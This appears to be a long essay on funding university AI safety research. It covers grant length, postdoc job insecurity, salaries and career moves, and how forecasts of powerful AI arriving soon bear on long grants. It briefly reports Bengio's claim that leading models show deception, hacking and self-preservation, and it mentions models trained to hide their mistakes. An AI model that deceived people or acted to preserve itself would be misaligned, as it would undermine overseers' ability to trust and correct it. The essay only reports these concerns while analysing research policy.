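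NIH tried a similar exchange with real grants in 2015, when it introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which lasted about 30% longer than its usual grants but provided 10–20% less money in total. One recipient was glad to be able to promise jobs to new postdocs near the end of a grant, because the budget was unlikely to vanish all at once. Other scientists feared that the smaller awards would force them to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that such a change would alter professors' choice of strategy by only about 1 percentage point, but the change could still matter a great deal to a postdoc deciding whether to join the lab.

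The survey left out postdocs and research scientists, but the differences among professors hint at how those groups might choose. Myers and Tham ranked the professors by traits that should make money more important than time, such as being older and more willing to take risks. The lowest-ranked fifth would give up $71,000 for an extra year on the average imaginary grant, while the highest-ranked fifth would give up $44,000. Postdocs are mostly younger than professors and have more to lose when a grant ends, so they may value time even more than the lowest-ranked professors do.

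### Which AI safety work needs years

In the example of the two methods, one year was enough to tell whether the new one worked, but some AI safety research takes much longer to judge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn is emerging from five bodies of work. The theory would start from basic principles and closely predict the results of experiments. It could help with generalisation, a central problem in AI safety, by showing developers how a model trained on a limited set of situations will behave in others.

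According to the paper, the theory should have a broad practical impact once it matures. A group that starts work on it with a two-year grant would probably have to apply for renewal long before anyone could judge the theory as a whole. But the group could report smaller results along the way. One of the five bodies of work consists of simplified cases that researchers can solve mathematically, and each solution can be its own paper.

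Work on new foundations, such as precisely defining what it means for an AI system to have a goal or to accept correction, may be harder to divide into short grants. The first few years might produce only failed definitions, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell a useful failure from a dead end.

The table gives rough judgements about what different kinds of work can achieve in a year. AI systems that write code and proofs are speeding up some of this work.

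| Type of work | Possible in a year | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Results for current models | Evidence that the test predicts behaviour in real use |
| Attacking current safeguards | A working attack and a proposed fix | A defence that survives several rounds of new attacks |
| Studying a model's internal workings | An explanation of one behaviour | Tools that also work on later models |
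| Theory of learning and generalisation | A solution for a simplified network | Reliable predictions about full-sized models |
| New foundations | A definition or a counterexample | A framework that other researchers can use |

A long line of research doesn't necessarily need a long grant. Azoulay and Li give the example of Gleevec, a drug for a form of leukaemia, which grew out of numerous NIH-funded studies between the 1960s and the 1980s. No single grant covered the whole period, and the first recipients could not have described the drug. Nintil's essay on science funding, *Fund People, not Projects V*, similarly argues that the physicist Max Planck could have explained his plans to reviewers at each stage of his work. Admirers of long-term funding present that work as a twenty-year quest that modern funders would not have supported, but according to the essay, Planck spent those years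 finding an important problem rather than working on a single one.

Both examples show that important work can survive a series of ordinary funding decisions, but both are successes. Lines of research that ended when a grant wasn't renewed leave much less evidence. Each renewal also puts staff jobs at risk, so a project can officially continue but lose the people who know how to do the work.

That risk varies with the kind of work. A tenured professor and a PhD student can develop a theory with little equipment, and teaching work can support the student between grants. Building tools for examining large models may need engineers and a research scientist for several years, all paid from soft money. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* cites anecdotal evidence that stable funding encourages innovation partly by letting scientists plan their hiring further ahead. Short grants may therefore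 do the most harm to long projects that depend on experienced staff, and less to long projects in pure theory.

### What short AI safety grants have produced

Little public evidence exists about the results of short AI safety grants, and most of it concerns individuals rather than university groups. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* describes one student whose grant from the Long-Term Future Fund replaced income from part-time jobs. He then produced several publications, won places on four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished his degree in March instead of June. He didn't need the whole grant. The fund also paid $1,500 in computing costs for a paper that introduced a test of how well models generalise in following instructions.

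Small sums can help someone finish a defined piece of work or get into a PhD programme. But a funder's account of its grants is likely to feature the successes, and nobody knows what the recipient would have done without the money.

An outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), reached less certain conclusions about the results. It was a deliberately quick check of what earlier recipients had done. Many of them had little presence online, so when a search found nothing, the reviewer couldn't tell whether they had produced nothing or just hadn't posted their work. The same problem would affect any attempt to judge short grants by counting papers. A grant that showed an idea to be wrong might have saved other groups a year of work, but it would look the same in the count as one that achieved nothing.

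A fair test would compare similar groups on grants of different lengths, with the same money per year. Azoulay and Li recommend that funders run randomised experiments on their own methods. A philanthropy could, for example, approve 40 university projects and choose by lot which 20 receive four years of funding and which 20 receive two years with a chance of renewal. It could then compare the two groups' research and count how many staff were still there after four years.

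### The case for short projects

AI companies release new models so often that a long project can end up studying obsolete ones. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models. The median comparison appeared online 474 days after the release of the models it tested. This median delay rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, when more than two-thirds of the comparisons covered models at least a year old.

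*Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) measured the gap in ability rather than age, using an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Among more than 12,000 papers, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available at the time, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests and used a model with a score on the index. Researchers who reported dates may have been more careful in general, or uncertainty about dates may inflate the 10.45-point figure.

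Slow funding makes the problem worse. Suppose a PI applies to NSF on 1 January for money to test the newest models. At NSF's target speed, a postdoc could start on 1 September and finish a one-year study the following August. The models would then be 20 months old, before any delay in publication. With a philanthropic grant at the 2025 target speed, the study could finish five months earlier.

But a shorter grant would not solve this by itself. The PI could test newer models when the postdoc arrives, if the funder allows it, and the group could publish sooner. In 2023, the models in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) had a median age of 142 days, compared with 261 days in journal articles. These audits show that evaluations date quickly, but they don't show that long grants are the cause, because none of them recorded how long the underlying grants lasted.

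Some findings also outlast the models studied. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. The audit warns against treating old studies as worthless, because a model's age alone doesn't show whether a discovery about how it works still holds. An explanation of why a training method makes models hide their mistakes could remain useful for as long as developers use the method, whereas a percentage score on a safety test may be out of date within a year.

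Small grants may also help researchers try new things. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors given smaller hypothetical grants were more likely to say they would start work in new directions, and those given larger ones tended to say they would expand existing projects. Reducing the grant from $2 million to $100,000 raised the share who chose new directions by about 5 percentage points, though this could be chance given the number of comparisons. A new project may require people who are hard to find, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so it is easier to begin with a small amount.

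A researcher on a five-year grant can run five one-year projects if the funder doesn't insist on the original plan, but a researcher on a one-year grant must win four renewals to run a five-year project. This favours longer grants when the funder trusts the group to notice that its topic has become less useful. But if the group keeps working on an outdated problem, a one-year grant lets the funder move the money four years sooner.

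## Does job insecurity drive researchers out of university AI safety groups?

Job insecurity probably drives some researchers out of university AI safety groups, but nobody has measured how many. Companies and nonprofits often offer higher pay, more computing power or closer access to new models, and these would attract people even if every university contract were permanent. The best evidence that insecurity has an effect of its own comes from medical research, where late grant renewals pushed postdocs and students out of work but had no clear effect on professors.

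### How to tell the reasons apart

A postdoc who moves to an AI company may gain a higher salary, a longer contract and a larger computing budget all at once, and might explain the move only as a better offer. One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the postdoc would still have left if the university had made the job permanent and changed nothing else.

| Reason for leaving | Would a permanent contract remove it? | Evidence that would point to it |
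|---|---|---|
| Pay | No | People with secure jobs leave for higher salaries |
| Computing power | No | Fewer people leave after a group gets more computing |
| Access to the newest models | No | Fewer people leave after a company gives the group access |
| Influence over how companies build AI | No | People turn down secure university posts to join company safety teams |
| Career prospects | Mostly | People leave long before their contracts end because they see few permanent posts ahead |
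| Visas | Partly | Foreign staff leave at different rates from colleagues on the same contracts |
| End of a contract | Yes | More people leave when a renewal is late for reasons unrelated to their work |

Expiring contracts and uncertain career prospects are both forms of insecurity, but they need different remedies. A five-year contract would spare a postdoc two or three renewals, though it would not create a professorship for them to move into.

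The timing of departures is weak evidence that job insecurity drives researchers out. Someone who wants a company salary may wait until their contract ends to finish a project, and would then look like someone who left because the money ran out. Late grant renewals are more informative because the delay changes a group's funding while pay, field and visa rules stay the same.

Tenured professors have the same limited access to computing and the newest models as their postdocs, but their jobs are secure. If professors left AI safety groups nearly as often as postdocs with similar outside offers, job insecurity would be a minor cause of postdocs' departures. Nobody appears to publish departure rates for either group.

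### How much more other employers pay

UC Berkeley's *Postdoctoral Employee* (2026) lists minimum salaries of $69,073 to $79,881 for computer science postdocs as of March 2026, and allows higher offers to meet competition. MIT FutureTech, a research group, advertised a postdoc on the limits of AI performance and safety for $65,000 to $75,000, adding that "MIT HR set these salaries, unfortunately". A PI may therefore be unable to match a rival offer even with a generous grant.

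Some universities pay more. Harvard University's *Postdoctoral AI Researcher in AI/ML for Foundation Models* (2026) offered $100,000 for a general AI post, and the one-year research scientist job at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) paid $124,200 to $156,000. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, pays most of its researchers $150,000 to $400,000, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)* notice.

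| Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Postdoc, MIT FutureTech | $65,000–$75,000 |
| Postdoc, Berkeley computer science (minimum) | $69,073–$79,881 |
| Buterin postdoctoral fellowship | $80,000 |
| AI postdoc, Harvard | $100,000 |
| Research scientist, CHAI | $124,200–$156,000 |
| Researcher, Alignment Research Center | $150,000–$400,000 |

Companies can pay much more than universities. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes reports that Meta had offered some highly experienced AI researchers seven- to eight-figure packages, and suggests these offers may be raising pay for new PhDs too. Those packages are for top researchers across AI, so they are a poor guide to what a company would pay an ordinary safety researcher.

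The bottom of the Alignment Research Center's salary range is nearly twice a typical postdoc's salary, so a postdoc who moves there might have left for the money alone. But university and nonprofit salaries for research scientists overlap. Someone who leaves a $150,000 job at CHAI for the same salary at a nonprofit must have another reason, which could be a one-year contract at CHAI.

### Where new AI PhDs go

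Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go into industry, but the share fell between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of those who went into industry, academia or government in 2024, 65% went to industry, down from 77% in 2022. Including graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations lowers the 2024 figure to 63%.

The number of graduates entering industry rose only slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. The AI Index treats this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. Academic contracts are unlikely to have become much more secure in two years, so the shift probably had another cause. Companies may have had limited openings while universities produced more graduates.

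More recent figures for computing as a whole show a reversal. The Computing Research Association (CRA) tracked US graduates from 63 departments and schools that answered its survey every year. Among graduates whose jobs it knew, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. NSF's grant cancellations in 2025 may have discouraged some graduates from taking academic jobs, but universities may also have had fewer jobs to offer, or companies may have had more.

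Neither source can show how many researchers leave university groups, because both record only what people do straight after a PhD. A graduate who takes a postdoc in an AI safety group and leaves for a company a year later counts as having entered academia. The totals also combine temporary academic posts with permanent ones. CRA's wider 2025 sample had no employment information for 578 of 2,093 US graduates, more than a quarter.

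### What researchers say in surveys

Some postdocs name insecurity as a reason to leave. In a survey by NIFU, a Norwegian institute that studies research and education, many preferred jobs in industry. Work pressure, poor pay and a shortage of permanent posts put them off becoming university researchers in Norway, according to Research Professional News' *Survey shows postdoc students leaving academia over high pressure and low pay*. A postdoc can have all three complaints, so the survey doesn't show whether a permanent post on the same low pay would have kept them.

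Funding cuts can put people off academic careers even in fields that AI companies don't recruit from heavily. After a fall in postdoc funding, King's College London surveyed 457 early-career physics researchers in the UK. Only 8% of those in particle physics, astrophysics and nuclear science would advise others to pursue a career in UK academia (Times Higher Education, *Physics postdocs ‘losing faith in UK careers’ after STFC cuts*, 2026). Those who wouldn't may still intend to stay in it themselves.

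American researchers' plans also changed as federal funding became less certain. In a March 2025 survey described in Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), a third of the respondents who had previously thought themselves likely or very likely to pursue an academic career no longer did. The government was tightening its policies on both research funding and international students at the time, and either could have changed their minds. In a survey of trainees described by AAU, 76% were satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD, down from 92% six months earlier.

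Other evidence suggests that many people leave because their interests change. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports an older study in which a lack of academic jobs did not explain the loss of interest. Many of those who lost interest cared less about basic research and developing their own projects, and more about turning technology into products. That explanation fits a safety researcher who joins a product team better than one who moves to a company to continue the same safety research.

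*What do Postdocs do Next*, a survey by the University of Cambridge Careers Service, drew replies from more than 500 former postdocs whose contracts had ended between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 64% took their next job in academia, but only 41% of that group got a permanent contract. So about 26% of all respondents moved straight into a permanent academic job, and about 38% into an academic job without a permanent contract. Another 18% took research posts in finance, business or industry.

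Just under 300 respondents chose their next job because it fitted their career plans. Others mentioned location, pay or useful experience. These are reasons for choosing a new job after a contract had ended, so they don't show how many people would have stayed at Cambridge if they could.

Some postdocs have no choice about leaving. Udesky (2025), in *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses*, reports on a National Postdoctoral Association survey and describes a biologist at the University of New Hampshire whose grant the NSF terminated in April 2025. A postdoc in that position may still want to stay in academia, so surveys of career preferences would miss such departures. Counts of job losses also leave out people who quit early to avoid losing their jobs.

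None of these surveys is about AI safety, where researchers with good outside offers can act on the same worries more easily.

### Moves in AI safety, 2024 to 2026

The clearest case of contracts ending and researchers leaving is the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. A longer grant alone would not have saved those jobs, because the faculty had stopped the institute from hiring.

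Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher and professor at the Université de Montréal, moved for a different reason. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe-by-design AI systems. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explains that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and points to evidence that leading models were becoming capable of deception, hacking and self-preservation. He planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, Quebec's academic AI institute, to concentrate on LawZero, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

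Other safety researchers have left companies for nonprofits. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that the public can't see how fast the companies' systems are improving. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He left for reasons of influence and accountability, which also matter to university researchers, but he did not move to a university.

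Public statements like these overrepresent senior researchers and people with a warning to give, who have a reason to publish an essay when they change jobs. A postdoc whose contract runs out may only update a web page. No public register appears to track where junior staff from university AI safety groups go, or why, so the lack of essays about expiring contracts isn't evidence that expiring contracts don't matter.

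### How secure are the alternatives?

Company safety teams can be short-lived. OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. That October it broke up a team that advised the company on its readiness for very powerful AI. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim of making AI benefit everyone, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

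The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that senior staff in several existing teams now handle parts of its work. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the reorganisation, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

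A company that closes a team can move its researchers to other work, so they keep their salaries but may lose their research topic. A university postdoc can usually count on the topic for the length of the grant, but the university usually has no money to keep them after it ends. Someone who cares mainly about a particular line of safety research could reasonably find either job insecure.

Company staff can also lose their jobs abruptly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI disputes, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was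 fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Tenure gives professors much stronger protection in such disputes, but postdocs and research scientists don't have it.

Nonprofits depend on donors, often the same ones that support university groups. LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, that money would last about four years. Most university postdocs can't expect funding for that long, but a researcher who moves to a nonprofit may still lose the job if a donor that funds both changes its priorities.

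Some nonprofit jobs also begin with a trial. The Alignment Research Center takes on visiting researchers for one to three months and expects to invite a third to a half of them to join full-time. Applicants with a clear research record can sometimes skip the visit.

### Bengio's call to leave the companies

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He acknowledges that company researchers have far more information and resources than the public, which gives them a real reason to stay.

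Bengio invites them to join LawZero and similar organisations, which he says need more people. The governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month, and he plans to raise billions more. The government money alone is over 16 times CHAI's second five-year grant. It could fund long contracts, though governments can revise their commitments.

Universities would find it hard to make a similar offer. Most of their permanent posts are professorships, which typically take most of a year to fill, and many company researchers don't want to teach or run a group. The usual alternative is a research scientist job, but these depend on grants, and CHAI's was for one year. A researcher who left a company that October could have exchanged an open-ended job for a contract that expired before the end of the next academic year.

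A few company researchers may accept fixed-term university posts despite the insecurity. Someone with savings from a company salary can afford a gap between contracts, and someone who leaves a company on principle may care more about independence than pay. But a university that relied on such people would be choosing its staff partly by wealth, and permanent research posts would give it more candidates to choose from.

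### How much difference does insecurity make?

A rough calculation shows why job insecurity may change the decisions of few postdocs but more research scientists. Suppose every grant-funded researcher faces the same risk as the postdoc in the earlier example, an expected loss of 1.2 months' pay each time a contract ends. The table spreads that loss over the length of the contract. The outside offer is $150,000, the bottom of the Alignment Research Center's range.

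| Researcher | University pay | Extra pay from moving | Expected cost of insecurity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc on a two-year contract | $80,000 | $70,000 | $4,000 |
| Research scientist on a one-year contract | $150,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

If renewal is certain, the postdoc will stay only if the advantages of the university, such as the freedom to choose topics and publish, are worth at least $70,000 a year to them. If renewal is uncertain, those advantages have to be worth at least $74,000. Insecurity therefore changes the decision only for postdocs who value them at between $70,000 and $74,000.

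For the research scientist, the two jobs differ financially only in their security. If the nonprofit job is secure, anyone who values the university's advantages at less than $15,000 a year should move, but they would all have stayed if renewal had been certain. A larger outside offer would again make pay the main reason to leave.

The calculation leaves out anxiety, moving costs and the chance that no grant arrives at all, so it understates how much salary many people would give up to avoid insecurity. A postdoc with children might give up $20,000 a year to avoid the same risk. Insecurity would then be decisive for people who otherwise prefer the university job by up to $20,000 a year, rather than $4,000. No survey has asked AI safety researchers how much salary they would give up for a longer contract, so the true figure is unknown.

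Insecurity probably affects when people leave more than whether they leave. A postdoc who plans to join a company in three years may leave after one if the next grant is uncertain. The group then loses two years of work from someone it has just trained, even though the postdoc would have joined a company anyway.

Job insecurity may hurt foreign researchers most, even if they don't leave most often. Many will need an employer to sponsor a visa if they want to stay in the United States. Nonresidents earned 50.4% of the US and Canadian computer science doctorates in CRA's 2025 survey, and the true share is probably higher because the residency of another fifth of graduates was unknown. In the survey AAU describes, plans to stay in the United States fell more among foreign students and researchers than among domestic students.

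A foreign postdoc can be tied to an insecure university job because most companies depend on the H-1B visa lottery. Universities are exempt from the annual limit on these visas. So are some nonprofits, such as the Alignment Research Center, but they have few positions. An American colleague with the same contract and the same doubts about the next grant can accept a company's offer in April, while the foreign postdoc may have to wait to hear whether the university will keep them on. If it doesn't, they risk losing both the job and the right to stay in the country.

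## Do long grants make sense if powerful AI may arrive within a few years?

Long grants can make sense even if AI transforms research by 2028, because a funder can promise someone five years of pay for work that produces results in the first year. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon are a better argument against projects that will produce nothing useful before 2031. They are also a good argument for paying quickly, whatever the length of the grant.

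### The case for short, fast grants

If AI can do most safety research by 2028, a project that finishes in 2031 may come too late. Companies may already have built the systems the project was supposed to make safe, or AI may have answered its question in a week. The same money might have done more good if spent in 2027.

Some forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, now expect powerful AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who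 expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been below 4%. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

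Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of dates. The head of its AI safety grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than he used to, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it takes much longer to arrive. Coefficient Giving also thinks money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years.

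Short timelines are one reason Coefficient Giving has shifted towards creating new organisations, and it closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. A university group could therefore lose a chance to apply for funding before anyone changes the length of a grant.

### How much value a late result keeps

Suppose that each year there is a chance h that AI makes a project's result worthless. A result due in T years then keeps, on average, (1−h)^T of its value. If h is 20%, a result due in two years keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its value, and one due in five years keeps 33%. If h is 5%, the figures are 90% and 77%.

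Published forecasts imply very different values of h, partly because they describe different milestones:

- The 35–65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 works out at roughly 30–60% a year.
- A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. That is 11–13% a year.
- Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038, according to an interview by Robert Wiblin. That is about 6% a year.
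- Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is under 4% a year.

The last column of the table shows how much more valuable a five-year result must be than a two-year result to be equally worth funding at the same cost.

| Yearly chance that AI overtakes the work | Value kept after 2 years | Value kept after 5 years | How much more the 5-year result must be worth |
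|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 12% | 77% | 53% | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 2 times |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3 times |
| 60% | 16% | 1% | 16 times |

A theory of how models generalise might easily be worth three times as much as a test of this year's models, but only a remarkable theory would be worth 16 times as much.

The formula also gives the loss from slow funding. In the earlier example of one proposal sent to two funders, the university had to wait 11 months longer to issue a contract with the slowest NSF award than with the philanthropic grant. That delay reduces the work's value by 18% at h = 20% and by 28% at h = 30%. A faster decision avoids this loss whether the grant lasts two years or five.

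### What uncertainty does to the sum

Forecast arrival dates for powerful AI have moved both earlier and later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's best-known scenario, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

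Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The sharp change came in November. A funder that reset its grant lengths after each update would have done so several times during a one-year grant.

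Other people have shortened their forecasts since the METR estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also finds many sceptics.

This uncertainty raises the expected value of long projects. Suppose a funder thinks h is equally likely to be 60% or 5%. A five-year result would keep 1% of its value if h is 60% and 77% if h is 5%, for an average of 39%. At the average h of 32.5%, it would keep only 14%. A funder that plugs its average forecast into the formula will therefore undervalue long projects, because most of their value comes from the possibility that AI arrives late.

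Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He recommends that governments prepare for early AI while also building institutions and technical approaches that may take many years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which calls itself a rough research note, applies similar reasoning to funders. It argues that people who can do useful work immediately should focus on AI arriving soon, but that funders may have more influence if AI arrives around 2035, because they would have time to build organisations and train researchers who could use the money well. Some of that preparation has to start now, so a funder can't simply wait to see which forecast is right.

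### Whether AI could finish the research

The formula also gives research no value until it is finished. Open Philanthropy questioned this assumption in its 2025 call. It accepted that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to become useful, but said there might still be time. AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society might slow its development, or AI assistants might speed up the research. Early groundwork could let those assistants start sooner and make them more reliable.

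Vladimir Nesov makes a stronger version of this argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He thinks even a badly incomplete theory could help people direct future AI systems that do research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. On this view, a group working on what it means for an AI system to have a goal should get as far as it can before AI takes over the work, even if humans alone would have needed decades to finish it.

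Several readers of Nesov's post disagreed. One guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and pointed out that every hour spent on it is an hour lost to work on current systems. The same reader worried that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another argued that a company's AI would take up only research that the company's leaders respected, so unfashionable work might go to waste. (Others replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models to continue it themselves.)

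Coefficient Giving has funded theory even though it expects powerful AI soon. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, which combines theory with experiments and plans to automate much of the work. Resolution argues that theory suits automation because a proof can screen out false progress that an experiment alone might miss. It isn't confident that this will work in time, since AI systems still make mistakes and may lack the judgement to choose good problems. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* contrasts theory done at "academic speed" with the much faster pace of AI companies.

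The argument therefore supports theory more than it supports long university grants. A professor could respond to it by asking for a larger computing budget as well as more years of salary.

### How long a funder commits, and how long the work takes

A researcher with a five-year job can produce useful results before the five years are up. Suppose two researchers each have five years of funding, and h is 20%. One produces a useful result at the end of every year. The other produces a single result at the end of year five, worth as much as the first researcher's five combined. On average, the first researcher's work keeps 54% of its value and the second's keeps 33%.

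A funder worried about short timelines could therefore offer the first researcher five years and ask the second whether any part of the project could be useful sooner.

Coefficient Giving's argument that money is worth more now than later doesn't favour two-year grants either. If a group gets a two-year grant and then a renewal, the second payment comes two years later, when by that argument it is worth less. A four-year grant paid up front would provide all the money now, and the PI could hire people for longer from the start.

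Money promised for 2030 can't help anyone else in 2027, which would be a serious drawback of long grants for a funder that had run out of money. But Coefficient Giving is mainly short of staff, and says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Longer grants would give its staff fewer renewals to investigate.

A long guarantee can waste money if AI overtakes the work. Suppose h, the yearly chance of that happening, is 20%, and a funder can either guarantee a postdoc five years or pay for two and then extend the grant a year at a time while the work remains useful. With extensions, the funder expects to pay for 2 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.56 years. The five-year guarantee costs about 40% more and buys the same amount of useful work if the postdoc would have stayed anyway. It is worth the extra money only if it attracts or keeps someone whose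 work is at least 40% more valuable.

| Yearly chance that AI overtakes the work | Years the funder expects to pay for with extensions | Extra cost of a five-year guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 9% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 40% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 63% |
| 60% | 2.2 | 122% |

These figures probably overstate the disadvantage of long grants. They are based on the assumptions that the postdoc can't switch to other useful work, that every extension arrives on time, and that nobody leaves while waiting for one. Evidence from late NIH renewals makes the last two doubtful.

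If powerful AI arrives soon, Forethought expects AI safety to lack researchers more than funding, because there would be little time to train new ones. Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Paying 40% more to get the right person could be a good use of money that is hard to spend well. It is less clear that a longer contract would attract that person. A candidate who expects AI to replace researchers by 2028 might care little about a salary promised for 2031, or might value the guaranteed pay even more.

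### A PhD student who starts in 2027

Published advice is divided on doing a PhD when powerful AI may arrive soon. At one extreme, Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, advises choosing a niche such as AI for biology or not starting a PhD at all, according to Windows Central. He expects even problems such as applying AI to robotics to be solved before a new student finishes.

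In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated how much a six-year delay would reduce the value of a career. He used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 91% chance that human-level AI had not yet arrived and a 41% chance that it would still not have arrived six years later. If work done after its arrival were useless, the delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. A PhD would then be worth doing if it made later work a little over twice as valuable.

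Under the discounting formula, a five-year PhD would have to make later work 1.3 times as valuable to be worthwhile at h = 5%, three times at 20% and six times at 30%. Few PhDs could increase its value sixfold. But these figures hold only if the student produces nothing for five years, and Lawsen argues that a PhD is closer to a junior research job. A student who publishes useful safety research in the second year has already contributed, whether or not they complete a thesis in 2032.

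A student whose main aim is to lead a research programme has more to lose from short timelines. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, estimate that learning to do this takes about five years, which makes a PhD unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away. They also value the security of a PhD, which offers three to five years of almost guaranteed funding, enough to try at least two ambitious and risky research agendas.

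The student can also leave early. Lawsen notes that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit one in Germany, advises students to decide before they start when they will reconsider. It also warns that students often lack the computing power and model access that important safety work needs, but accepts that stable employment and visas can be good reasons to enrol.

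A funded PhD place therefore commits the university for much longer than it commits the student. If a student in the example group left after two years, the group would stop spending $81,000 a year and could use the money for someone else.

Applying to a PhD is a smaller commitment than starting one. Bilal Chughtai points out in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) that almost a year passes between the application and the first term. Someone who applies in December 2026 can wait until September 2027 to decide whether to start. By then, it should be clearer whether the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is coming true.

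### A postdoc or research scientist hired in 2027

For a postdoc who starts in September 2027, a two-year contract covers most of the period that matters if AI transforms research by 2028 or 2029. The start date may then matter more than the end date. But a postdoc who spends three months of those two years looking for the next job loses an eighth of the time, when the work is supposed to be most valuable. A four-year contract would let them put off the search. If AI doesn't transform research until the late 2030s, the longer contract helps because it leaves time to recover from a failed first year.

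New nonprofits may not provide many of these jobs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch, but doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It recognises that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and has asked how the field could create posts like postdocs for those with their own ideas. Universities already have such posts, but most are short.

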